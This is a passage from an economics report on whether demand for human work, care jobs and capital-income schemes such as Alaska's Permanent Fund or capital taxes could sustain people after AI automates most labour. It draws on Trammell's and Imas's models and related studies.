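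Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, uses ordinary jobs as evidence instead. In EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, he points out that a mechanical piano could replace a pianist in the 1890s, yet bars and hotels still hire pianists. The United States has more than 200,000 working musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850. But one of his readers noticed that the population has grown much faster. Since 1900, the number of musicians has risen about two and a half times and the population more than four and a half times, so there are a little over half as many musicians per person as there were then.

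Ozimek's other main example is the waiter. In 2013 the Chili's restaurant chain introduced tablets on which diners could order and pay, and thousands of restaurants now have them. The United States still has 1.9 million waiters, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number to fall by only 1% over a decade. Ozimek says that the job has been fully automated "on paper", but this is an overstatement, because the tablets don't bring food to the table. His better evidence is that expensive restaurants use tablets less and have more staff per table. Their customers choose to pay for services they could easily do without, such as having someone pull out their chair.

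He accepts that this preference often loses to price and quality. Cinemas dismissed their musicians when films got recorded sound, and most people buy factory-made furniture. He also accepts that competition from AI could push some wages below what workers would take. He proposes that the government top up low wages. This works only if employers still want at least some human workers, and he thinks the appeal of the human touch guarantees that they will.

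Some jobs may stay human even if customers would prefer a machine. McGurk and Khachaturov call this work accountability labour. Clients pay doctors, lawyers and engineers partly to answer for mistakes, and the law often requires a licensed person. Voters may also refuse to let an AI serve as a judge or legislator, however good its decisions. A legal requirement doesn't depend on people preferring human company, but a legislature can repeal it. It may also protect few jobs. If a doctor must approve every prescription, one doctor could approve hundreds a day while AI did the rest of the work.

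McGurk and Khachaturov expect the premium for human work to be high but to support only a limited number of livelihoods. The best customers would be people who got rich from owning AI, and most of the workers AI displaced could not afford the services. They also stress that buyers need a way to check that a human did the work. A customer can watch a local carpenter build a table, but someone buying an essay or a song online cannot see it being made, and convincing fakes would lower the price of human work. Certification could help, but they warn that it might require employers to monitor workers constantly, or let the platform that issues the certificates keep most of the premium.

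### Care as an employer

If the relational sector does absorb many people, it will most likely do so in care and teaching. Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans, about three in ten workers, in education, care, hospitality and similar services. The figure includes billing clerks and others whom patients and pupils don't ask for, so it overstates how many people hold their jobs because they are human.

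In June 2026, private providers of health care and social assistance had 23.9 million workers, who held roughly 15% of all payroll jobs in the United States. In the year to July they added roughly 51,000 jobs a month while employment elsewhere was weak. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the sector to add nearly two million more jobs between 2024 and 2034. About 740,000 of those would be for aides who help people at home, almost three times the number of new jobs it expects for software developers.

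Schools could use many more teachers. Cutting the average American class by a fifth would take about 920,000 more, and children would probably benefit. Tennessee's Project STAR experiment randomly assigned 11,571 pupils to classes of about 15 or 22. Pupils in the smaller classes did better at school, and their college attendance rate at age 20 was 1.8 percentage points higher than the 26.4% rate for pupils in the larger classes. But no pupils had an AI tutor, so the experiment can't show that the extra attention has to come from a human.

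Care work is growing mainly because the population is ageing, and old people need help with washing, dressing and getting to appointments. The growth has little to do with AI or a new taste for human contact. Much of the work is physical, which an AI without a capable robot cannot do. The pay is poor. The median home aide earned $17.21 an hour in May 2025, less than the $19 that CBS News gives as the average for a Starbucks barista. Families may value an aide's kindness enormously and still be unable to pay more for it. Governments fund a large part of care, so they would have to decide to raise the rate.

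The sociologist Allison Pugh has a different reason for thinking that care needs people. She interviewed more than a hundred people, including teachers, doctors, therapists and a funeral director, about what she calls connective labour, the work of making another person feel seen. In Fetterolf's *The Unique Magic That Happens When Two People Come Together*, she argues that the relationship makes the teaching or healing work, so an employer that cuts it to save time damages the service it sells. Pugh worries that many employers are already doing this by giving staff scripts to follow and data to enter. A therapist who reads from a manual is easier to replace with software, and the client may miss the therapist less.

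### Whether people will go on preferring people

Everything so far depends on customers still wanting a human when AI does the job as well. Researchers can test part of this by keeping the service the same and changing only who people believe provided it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) did this in nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, who described an emotional experience and received a sympathetic reply. AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive. If they suspected that the supposed human had used AI, their ratings fell, much as bids did in the art auctions.

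The belief that somebody cares is worth something apart from the words, but the words matter too, and AI may be better at them. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) varied both the real source of a reply and the label on it. Replies from AI made people feel more heard than replies from humans did, but the AI label made them feel less heard. A human listener therefore keeps the advantage only as long as customers value having a human more than they value the AI's greater skill. The skill gap would presumably widen under full cognitive automation. It is unclear whether the label would matter as much then, because the experiments were done when most people had known chatbots for only a few years.

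Feeling supported by one message also doesn't show that someone would pay for a year of therapy. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to treatment in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They gave a therapy chatbot to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders, and put the others on a waiting list. After four weeks, the chatbot's users had improved more, and they rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist. Because the trial compared the chatbot only with waiting, it can't show that the chatbot works as well as a therapist or that people would choose it over one. But the bond ratings make it harder to argue that patients can form a working relationship only with another person.

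For some purposes, people may prefer the machine. Pugh, who wants to protect human care, acknowledges considerable research showing that people are more honest with computers because they don't expect a computer to judge them. Someone ashamed of a debt or a drinking habit might pay extra to avoid dealing with a human. Pugh replies that a society loses something when these encounters disappear, even if each client is satisfied. That may be true, but customers don't usually pay for benefits to society at large, so the argument supports public funding but doesn't show that there will be demand for human service.

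McGurk and Khachaturov distinguish professional care from companionship. They think a therapist's client is buying the attention of someone who chose to give it and is responsible for the result, which software cannot supply. They are less confident about companionship, because people have formed attachments to chatbots such as Replika, often where they had no human alternative. A chatbot that keeps a lonely person company for almost nothing takes no work from a therapist that person could never have afforded. But it might take some from cafes and bars, where many people have been paying for company as well as a drink.

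## Singers in medieval Mongolia: how large can the market for human work be?

People could always prefer human waiters and therapists and still spend only a small part of their income on them. In the standard economic models of automation, as in Restrepo's, labour's share of income falls towards zero once machines can do everything. In his March 2026 essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell makes the best case he can against that prediction, then explains why he still thinks it is roughly right.

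He writes about the labour share and takes no position on whether wages would rise. He also points out that a labour share above zero might be little comfort to most workers, because it could settle below 5%, or stay higher only because a few star entertainers earned enormous sums.

### How a mild taste for human work could take over

Trammell imagines an economy with two kinds of goods. Machines make one kind, in quantity K per person. The other kind is human work that buyers want for its own sake, in quantity L. A person's satisfaction, which economists call utility, is:

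u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. As machine goods increase, the first part rises towards a limit of 10, while the second part has a limit of 1. People in this economy could live well without any human work, and even their first concert adds little compared with their first machine-made goods.

Prices depend on how much satisfaction one more unit would add. If a concert ticket added twice as much as a shirt but cost the same, people would buy tickets instead of shirts until tickets cost twice as much. One more unit of machine goods adds 10e^−K, and one more unit of human work adds e^−L. The number of people is fixed, so L stays at 1 and another unit of human work always adds about 0.37. Multiplying each quantity by its price gives total spending, and so the labour share:

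labour share = 0.37 ÷ (0.37 + K × 10e^−K)

| Machine goods per person (K) | Value of one more unit | Spending on machine goods | Spending on human work | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.49 | 0.37 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 0.37 | 99% |

Between the last two rows the quantity of machine goods doubles, but the value of one more unit falls to about 1/150 of what it was, because people already have so much that they will hardly pay for more. Their taste for human work is still mild, and human work comes to dominate their spending only because they have nothing else worth buying. Wages also rise relative to the price of machine goods. A unit of human work costs a tenth of a unit of machine goods in the first row and 810 units in the last.

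The numbers 10 and 1 don't matter much. If doubling the supply of a good cuts its price in half, total spending on it stays the same. If the price falls by more than half, spending shrinks. When satisfaction from machine goods has a ceiling, the price must eventually fall by more than half with each doubling.

Trammell thinks most economists overlook this possibility because they make two simplifying assumptions. They treat everything the economy makes as a single "output", so human work can stay valuable in their models only if building machines also requires it. They also assume that rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same proportions, which rules out luxuries. He doubts both assumptions, so the models alone don't give a good reason to expect the labour share to vanish.

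### Why the Mongolians did not spend everything on songs

He then applies the same reasoning to Mongolia in the year 1000. People there produced horses, cheese and yurts, and a few sang for a living. A local economist could have argued that herders would get better at producing horses and cheese until everyone had plenty, while a song would always take as long to sing. The economist could have concluded that people would eventually spend nearly all their income on songs. After a thousand years of economic growth, the share of income Mongolians spend on songs is still close to zero.

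The imaginary economist went wrong by assuming that people would only ever have the same few things to buy. Someone with enough horses would rather have a first car or smartphone than twice as many horses. Inventions like these raised the ceiling on satisfaction. Trammell writes the ceiling as N and lets it grow:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^−L)

Suppose that machine goods per person increase from 10 to 100, with L still fixed at 1. The result depends on what happens to the ceiling:

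| | Machine goods per person (K) | Ceiling (N) | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 9% |
| No new inventions | 100 | 10 | 99% |
| Some new inventions | 100 | 30 | 9% |
| Many new inventions | 100 | 100 | 1% |

The same growth in production can therefore raise the labour share to 99% or cut it to 1%. When production grows tenfold, inventors need only triple the ceiling to stop the labour share from rising. In the last row, an hour's pay buys as many machine goods as it did at the start, and the goods are better. Workers are no poorer, but owners have become much richer by comparison.

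Trammell expects the ceiling to keep rising because advanced AI could do the inventing. American spending on research and development has grown from less than 1% of national income before 1950 to 3.5%, and he thinks that if good ideas get harder to find, machine-run research could absorb much of the money that might have gone to singers. But nobody has measured N, so he can't show that it will rise fast enough. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he says his central prediction is that singers will remain neglected, but that it "could go either way".

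The Mongolian story is also more about what people bought than about wages, because people who bought saddles or cheese instead of songs were still paying for somebody's labour.

### Coca-Cola and the arts

Trammell finds the same pattern in the market for soft drinks. If the only two sodas were Coke and 7Up, and factories made more and more 7Up but no more Coke, people would tire of 7Up and the share of soda spending that went to Coke would rise. The Coca-Cola Company is in a better position than workers because it can limit the supply of Coke to the most profitable quantity, while workers can't all agree to work less. Yet the original drink's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, because other firms invented new drinks rather than flooding the market with 7Up.

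But many people would happily drink something else if Coke got too expensive, and it is unclear whether they would accept a robot nurse in place of a human one as readily. Trammell accepts that the comparison may fail here. He notes that people spend more in total to watch humans play chess than to watch programs play, and he finds it hard to imagine people spending more on robot football than on human football. But he thinks that being the original is usually a weak advantage. The *Mona Lisa* might be worth about $900 million, based on a 1962 insurance valuation, while the film *The Da Vinci Code* took the equivalent of $1.2 billion in cinemas. The example is odd, because the film had human actors.

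The arts are also a small employer. Spending on arts, entertainment and recreation is 1.1% of American national income, and the sector's wages are less than 0.6%. Mining accounts for 1.2%. If performers were the only workers customers wanted for being human, that preference would have to become many times more important to replace today's wages.

### Hubmer's race between preferences and technology

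Arts spending is a narrow measure, but Imas also uses household data from *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023), which cover everything that American households buy. In a 2018 draft of the paper, Hubmer calculated the labour share of several hundred goods and services by tracing them back through their supply chains, so that the labour share of a car, for example, includes wages at the steelworks. He then combined these figures with the spending records of about 92,000 households.

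The share of household spending that goes to workers' wages is 6 to 8 percentage points higher near the top of the income distribution (the 90th percentile) than near the bottom (the 10th). So economic growth should raise the labour share, as Imas would expect. Yet the American labour share was roughly stable until about 1980 and then fell.

Hubmer's explanation is that equipment got cheaper, and firms used it to replace workers. The labour share fell most for goods whose production relies heavily on equipment. He used a model of the economy to estimate how much each force had changed the labour share, in percentage points:

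| | 1950–1982 | 1982–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms replacing labour with capital | −3.6 | −8.0 |
| Households getting richer | +4.2 | +3.5 |
| Households switching to cheaper, capital-intensive goods | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Total change in the model | +0.4 | −5.5 |
| Actual change | +0.2 | −6.8 |

Rising incomes helped workers in both periods. They made up for the effect of cheaper equipment in the first period but not in the second, when equipment prices fell faster. If AI makes equipment prices fall even faster, the effect in the first row will probably get worse for workers. Incomes might also grow faster, but in Hubmer's theory the labour share falls if growth depends strongly enough on improvements in capital.

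Trammell goes beyond Hubmer's data. He thinks capital gained ground largely because inventors kept finding new uses for it. People first burned oil in lamps, for example, and later used it for cars, jets and plastics. His explanation is plausible, but Hubmer's model can't test it because its list of goods is fixed.

Like the historical figures on services, Hubmer's data include wages for work that customers would be happy to have a machine do. Full cognitive automation would therefore eliminate some of the 4.2 and 3.5 points that helped workers.

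### What else people could buy

Besides new inventions, human work competes for spending with things that will stay scarce however many machines there are, such as beachfront land, old paintings, clear flight paths for private jets and anything protected by a patent. Trammell sees no reason why people who have grown tired of ordinary goods should spend their money on concerts rather than on these.

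Some machine-made goods also stay valuable in large quantities because people use them to compete. Suppose two countries have 100 military drones each. A country that wants a 10% advantage needs 10 more. If both have 1,000, it needs 100 more, so each extra drone is worth a tenth as much. But there are ten times as many drones, so total spending on them stays the same instead of shrinking to nothing, as spending on machine goods did in the first table. Trammell considers this a natural middle case, in which labour keeps some share of income but never gets close to all of it.

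Contests can also be better or worse for workers. If the larger force nearly always wins a war, each extra drone is as valuable as the last, and military spending could absorb almost the whole economy. In a lawsuit, once both sides have excellent AI lawyers, hiring more may not change the verdict, and spending on law would then fall. This argument assumes people don't insist on human soldiers or lawyers.

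### Time spent with people

So far, machines have competed with human work only for money. Trammell's most damaging objection for workers is that machines will also compete for customers' time. At present, people can benefit from most labour without giving up any of their day, since a shirt takes no longer to wear if somebody sewed it by hand. But if human work is valuable only for the human contact, customers have to spend time on that contact. He changes the formula so that L is the fraction of a person's time spent on human goods:

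u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

The person spends the rest of their time, 1 − L, enjoying machine goods, whose quality is N. Moving a little time from machines to people gains 1 unit of satisfaction for each unit of time and loses N(1 − e^−K). Human goods are therefore worthless whenever:

N(1 − e^−K) > 1

In that case, any time spent with a human performer makes the person worse off, even if the performance is free. This happens once K passes 0.69 if N is 2, but never happens if N is below 1. Unlike Trammell's other arguments, this one implies that wages could fall as well as the labour share, because nobody would pay for a performance they wouldn't attend for free.

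He gives the example of taxis. Many passengers already prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber with a driver, and he expects that almost everyone eventually will, especially once a robot helps with the bags. A rich person who prefers the Waymo would not take the Uber even if it were free. Likewise, someone who eats a meal cooked by a person gives up one that a machine could have cooked better.

One reader of Trammell's essay objected that a taxi is too easy a case, because passengers just want to get somewhere, while in some services the other person is what the customer wants. The formula also treats the tenth hour of machine entertainment as being as enjoyable as the first, which is why the people it models give up human goods completely. Real people get bored, and someone who had spent all day in a marvellous simulation might still want to talk to a person in the evening.

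People who want human company might not pay for it, though. Friends and relatives provide it for free, and people without jobs would have more time for each other. The market for human company could therefore be small even if the desire for it is strong.

The time limit matters more if few people have money. Ten thousand owners could each pay a large staff, but they couldn't spend an evening with millions of different entertainers. Trammell mentions that it helps workers that something a customer enjoys for an hour can take far more than an hour to make. A four-minute song, for example, may have taken its writer years. He is less impressed by adding a token human step, such as a single hand-sewn stitch in a machine-made sweater, because he doubts that many people would care about it.

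### Status without servants

Alfano and Maffettone expected people who already had everything to compete for status by buying other people's time. Trammell replies that the rich can also compete by owning things. They buy football clubs and newspapers, and he thinks founding a rocket company appeals to them partly because it impresses people. In the purest case, they just try to be richer than each other. Once machines can build machines, this kind of competition requires no workers.

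People who compete like this also save more than people who spend their money on dinners and entourages, so they will own a growing share of all wealth. Trammell writes that two rivals trying to outdo each other's fortunes could in principle push the labour share to zero. A single person with a goal that always needs more machines could do the same. For example, a philanthropist who believed that machines could run happy artificial minds might want to create as many of these minds as possible.

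In the conversation with Patel, Imas accepts that the argument works if someone wants wealth for its own sake, but he thinks few people do. Rich industrialists wanted admiration, so they built libraries. Trammell answers that a few such people are enough, and that some already exist. They haven't taken over the economy because they die and their heirs or foundations spend the money. Longer lives or better-run trusts could let their fortunes keep growing, although taxes on capital could prevent that.

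### What Imas and Trammell disagree about

At the end of his own essay, Imas replied that he and Trammell were asking different questions. Trammell wants to know where the labour share ends up after machines have multiplied without limit, whereas Imas wants to know what people in rich countries will buy, and where they will work, as AI makes ordinary goods cheap. Trammell answered in the comments that his question is the one that matters for the labour share, because AI will also speed up the invention of new goods, which Imas's formal model leaves out. Imas then conceded that he had overstated the difference between their questions.

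Imas and Trammell still differ somewhat. If the labour share fell to 25% in fifty years and 1% in five hundred, Imas would be right about the future that people now alive care about most, and Trammell about the long run. Trammell also usually writes about performers, while Imas counts the nearly 50 million Americans in care, teaching, hospitality and similar work. Trammell accepts that if medicine and coffee shops are partly relational, spending on human contact may have grown a great deal since the Middle Ages.

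But they also disagree about facts. Imas claims that the labour share will not fall to zero, and Trammell expects that it probably will. Imas's evidence is what billionaires buy today. Trammell thinks this is no more useful than studying a rich man in medieval England to predict how an American on $40,000 a year would spend money in 2026. The medieval rich also spent more on human work than their poorer neighbours did, but people later invented other things that they wanted to buy.

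Imas replied that today's billionaires are better evidence than a medieval lord because they can already choose from a huge range of machine-made goods. That is a fair point, but billionaires can't choose goods that only a far more capable AI could invent. They also spend little of their wealth. Patel gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares, where it pays for data centres.

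In the same conversation, Imas concedes that the labour share goes to zero if the variety of machine-made goods grows fast enough and the variety of human ones doesn't. New kinds of human service will surely appear, but Trammell expects fewer of them, because they are limited to what humans can do.

Better data could settle part of this. Imas gives the example of a doctor who now fills in insurance forms, phones drug companies and talks to patients. If AI took over everything except the talking, researchers could ask patients how much more they would pay to hear a diagnosis from a person. Answers to questions like this would show how much of those 50 million people's pay depends on their being human. But Patel points out that nobody can yet collect data on demand for products that don't exist.

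## Alaska's oil dividend: who would pay for a life without wages?

Imas and Trammell disagree about how much people would spend on human work, but both assume that people have money to spend. Patel raised the problem with this assumption in their conversation. People might sell coffee and ballet to one another, but they would also buy machine-made goods. The machines would not buy coffee or ballet in return, so money would keep flowing out of the human economy.

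Suppose the residents of a town have savings of 1,000 between them, own no machines, and earn money only by selling services to each other. The barber pays the singer and the singer pays the cook, which leaves the town's total unchanged. Each year they also spend 50 on machine-made food, power and medicine, so after twenty years they have nothing left. If they instead own machines worth 1,000 that yield 5% a year, they receive 50 every year, which covers these purchases indefinitely.

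Once its savings are gone, the town can keep going only if:

sales to outsiders + income from capital + government payments ≥ purchases of machine-made goods

Falling prices would help. If the same goods got 10% cheaper every year, the town would spend 50, then 45, then 40.5, and the total would never exceed 500. But rent and energy might not get cheaper, and many people would start with no savings. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1% own 54% of the public company shares that American households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. About half of what the poorer half own is property, usually a home, which gives them shelter but doesn't earn money from AI.

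### One buyer for ninety-nine sellers

If 1% of people own the machines and everyone else lives by selling services to those owners, each owner has to buy services from 99 people. If those people each work 40 hours a week, they provide 3,960 hours of service a week, enough to keep about 24 people working for each owner around the clock.

The owners can buy less if the sellers also buy from each other. Suppose each seller earns 1 and spends a fifth of it on machine-made goods. The 99 sellers then pay the owner about 20, and the owner has to spend only that much on human services to return the money to them. The owner could even pay the whole 20 to one admired singer, and everyone else could live on the money as the singer and then others spent it. But the owner doesn't have to spend the 20, and with 99 people competing for each customer, the customer can largely set the terms.

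### Would the economy shrink?

If wages collapsed, owners could still sell to each other, but they might not want to buy much. Imas illustrates this in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an imaginary island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Machines take over both jobs, so the workers have nothing to spend. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. The machines could produce 10,000 units, but the owners buy only 200, so the island's output falls even though its technology has improved.

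He then puts numbers on a larger economy. Baseline spending is what people buy whatever their income, and output depends on how much of each extra dollar they spend:

output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − share of each extra dollar spent)

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% | 5% |
| Workers spend, of each extra dollar | 90 cents | 90 cents |
| Owners spend, of each extra dollar | 20 cents | 20 cents |
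| Average across all income | 62 cents | 23.5 cents |
| Baseline spending | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 100 | 52 |

Output falls by almost half, although prices have dropped 30%. To keep it at 100, baseline spending would have to double.

The calculation assumes that owners don't invest the money they don't spend. They could, though Imas estimates that investment would have to rise from 15% of output to over 50% to make up for the missing spending. He thinks output is unlikely to fall, because owners would find new things to want, including human services that give them status, and governments would respond. Patel finds it implausible that people who had such powerful AI would stop wanting to build data centres.

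Similar fears spread in early 2026 after an essay from the research firm Citrini. In its scenario, white-collar workers lose their jobs while the owners of computing power grow enormously rich (Brady, 2026). Analysts at the financial firm Citadel replied that a lasting slump would require several things at once, including almost complete replacement of labour, hardly any new investment and no government response (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI*, 2026).

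Imas also discusses a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which decline comes more slowly. Young people save out of their wages, and their savings pay for the economy's machines. If software pushes wages down, they save less and the stock of machines shrinks. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below where it started. With a higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off.

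Imas is probably right that output would keep growing. If so, owners can't be counted on to share their income just to keep their customers. Someone would have to make them pay, or other people would have to own some of the machines.

### The Alaska Permanent Fund

Alaska has paid its residents an income from capital since 1982. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to create the Permanent Fund, which receives part of the state's oil and mineral revenue and invests it around the world. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*, the first dividend law would have given adults $50 for each year they had lived in Alaska since statehood. The US Supreme Court struck down that law, and the legislature replaced it with equal payments to residents, including children.

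The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026), which manages the money, valued the fund at $91.9 billion in June 2026. That is about $147,000 for each of the roughly 625,000 people who receive a dividend. Each year the state withdraws 5% of the fund's average value over five years, so the fund works much like the town that owned machines. The next withdrawal is $4.0 billion, or about $6,400 per recipient.

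Residents get much less than that. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists this year's payment as $1,200, including $200 for energy costs. Most of the withdrawal pays for public services, and it now supplies more than 60% of the revenue the state can spend freely, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation.

For one family that Fortune (2025) interviewed, three dividends of $1,000 covered a $2,600 heating fuel bill. But a $1,200 dividend equals about 70 hours' pay for the median American home aide, who earns roughly $35,800 a year working full time. To pay every recipient that wage from a 5% annual withdrawal, and spend nothing on public services, Alaska would need a fund of about $450 billion, nearly five times what it has.

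The small payment also limits what the best-known study of the dividend can show. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble Alaska before the payments began. The dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Jones and Marinescu think the cash may have led some people to work less while recipients' extra spending created jobs for others. Employment did better in businesses that serve local customers, which fits that explanation.

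The study is good evidence that a modest permanent payment doesn't make people give up work. *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?* (Peck, 2023) puts the payment at around $2,000 a person or $3,900 a household, so nearly everyone still needed wages. The local boost also depended on shops and restaurants hiring people to serve the extra customers. Under full cognitive automation with capable robots, those businesses might buy machines instead.

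### How the state cut the payment

Alaska used to base the dividend on the fund's average investment earnings over five years. In 2016, after a fall in oil prices had left the state with a large deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for it. The Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024) reports that legislators have set the amount in budget negotiations since 2017. The figures up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*:

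| Year | Payment per person |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 |
| 2021 | $1,114 |
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,200 |

In 2025 Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a dividend of about $3,900, and the legislature approved $1,000. KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) calls it the smallest payment in the state's history after inflation. But the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) put the total cost at $685.3 million, more than the budget of any state department except education and health. Larger dividends leave less money for schools and clinics. The newspaper also reports that legislators have recently approved larger dividends in election years, and the dividend did rise in 2026, to $1,200. Sabbatini (2026), in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, attributes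 the extra $200 to high oil prices during the Iran war.

The fund has lasted fifty years and grown, but the dividend has depended on what else the state needed. Residents own no shares in the fund that they could sell or defend in court as their property. The fund's trustees want a constitutional amendment to protect the money, but the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2025 APFC Annual Report* (2025) explains that their plan would still let the legislature decide the dividend. A government that had lost its revenue from taxing wages would be under even more pressure to spend such a fund on things other than dividends.

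Alaska also had oil royalties to start its fund with, but most governments have no such claim on the AI industry. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income. Taxing away all of that income would replace about a twelfth of what workers earn now, so a fund large enough to replace wages would need money from other sources.

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel think that money should come from a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They draw on the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that the rich get ever further ahead because they save more and earn better returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulated capital, their returns on it fell and labor became more valuable. That would no longer happen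 if robots could do the work without people.

Wealth would then go to whoever saved most. If two heirs start with equal fortunes that earn 10% a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends half the income, the first will be about ten times as rich after fifty years. Trammell and Patel would also tax large inheritances heavily and give money to children who inherit little, partly because they think taxing inheritances would do less to discourage saving than taxing the living.

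The tax has to be global because owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an owner has equal amounts invested in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If the owner puts all new investment in the other country, it will have twice as much of the owner's capital as the first after about a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return. The country with the lowest tax might then grow so powerful that the rest could not punish it. Trammell and Patel admit they have no good solution to this.

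Albrecht (2026) makes two objections in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*. The first is that labour's share of income falls to zero only under extreme conditions: either machines can replace workers perfectly in every task, or investors keep finding it worthwhile to add machines forever. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, every new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many already exist. Otherwise investment stops, and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

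His second objection is that workers would end up paying the tax. If savers insist on a 4% return after tax and the government takes half, machines have to earn 8% before tax. People build fewer machines until they are scarce enough to earn that much, and wages fall because workers have less equipment. A worldwide tax stops owners from moving their money abroad, but they can still spend it instead of investing it.

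This is a serious problem while most people live on wages, which is the period Albrecht has in mind. But he doesn't count what workers could gain from the revenue. The ten-worker economy from the start of this report shows how much that depends on timing. If the government took 10% of capital income and shared it equally, each worker would get, at most:

| | Wage per worker | Payment per worker from the tax |
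|---|---|---|
| Today | 6 | 0.4 |
| Later | 12 | 8.8 |
| Much later | 24 | 998 |

The actual payments would be lower, because the tax would discourage investment. In the first row, a 7% fall in wages would cancel the gain. In the last row, workers could lose all their wages and still be far richer.

A flat tax on spending would avoid most of Albrecht's second objection. Trammell and Patel added a note to their essay saying that such a tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving. They reject it as the main solution because ownership would still become more concentrated. The tax could still give people an income, even if it did nothing about extreme fortunes. However, owners who reinvest nearly everything could pay little for decades.

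### Would rich countries choose to share?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect governments to fund a life without wages. They accept that wages may fall below what people need to survive, but point out that social spending in developed countries has risen from less than 10% of national income in the early twentieth century to 15–35% today. They also argue that if the rich controlled politics, they would have abolished progressive taxes long ago. They calculate that if AI made the American economy ten times larger and tax revenue grew in proportion, the country could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

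All three work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work as soon as possible, and their essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. Their calculation also skips the difficult step of changing how Social Security, the American public pension, is funded. The program gets most of its money from a tax on wages, so if wages collapse, its revenue won't grow with the economy unless legislators find something else to tax.

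The trend in social spending comes from a period when governments needed people's work and the taxes on it. Barnett and colleagues compare the future to Qatar, where migrants make up 94% of the workforce and citizens get minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. Even if such a state can afford to pay its citizens, they may not keep any political leverage.

They also say that machines can't take most people's jobs without making the economy much richer. In the conversation with Patel, Trammell described a possible exception. If an AI costs $99 to do what a worker did for $100, and the $99 is spent on chips and electricity, the worker loses $100 and the economy gains only $1. He thinks this is unlikely to last, because AI good enough to replace so many people would probably cost much less than they do.

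Imas worries more about a slow transition. Telephone companies took about twenty years to replace their operators, many of whom ended up in worse-paid jobs. Governments acted quickly during the Covid pandemic because it was an emergency. If AI pushed a few people at a time into worse jobs, politicians might never feel they had to act.

### Giving people shares

Imas prefers universal basic capital, in which everyone owns part of the economy's productive property, to cash payments that a government can reduce. He wants a public wealth fund in which each citizen has a stake that they cannot sell, so that nobody loses it to a scam or because they are short of money one month. He cites Alaska as an example, but Alaskans receive a payment that their government can reduce. His version would have to give citizens property rights in the fund, and a government could still tax their returns.

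Imas also says that a fund wouldn't discourage investment the way taxes on profits do. That depends on how the government raises the money, which Trammell points out is a separate decision from how to hand it out. He suggests using a broad tax to buy shares at market prices and giving them to people, instead of seizing shares in the best-known AI company. A tax on spending could pay for this.

The fund would then have to choose what to buy. Patel asks what would happen if it bought shares in Anthropic and an unknown robotics company took over the market instead. The fund could spread its money across many companies, but private firms now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000, and ordinary investors can't easily buy into them. A large public fund could, which is an argument for owning shares collectively. Trammell and Patel also mention the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal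 to merge leading AI projects into a few companies that sell shares to the public and that governments regulate like utilities. This proposal would help people who could afford the shares.

Funds also take time to grow. Imas thinks a government facing mass layoffs within six months would need something faster, such as a negative income tax. This pays people with no earnings a basic amount and taxes anything they earn on top of it. He expects countries to need several of these policies at once.

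All these plans are for countries with something to tax. Poor countries have been catching up largely by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, and Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once machines no longer need workers. A poor country could buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Alaska buys shares around the world, but it would have to find the money before other countries stop paying for its people's work.

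## Gulf citizens: living on a state that does not need their work

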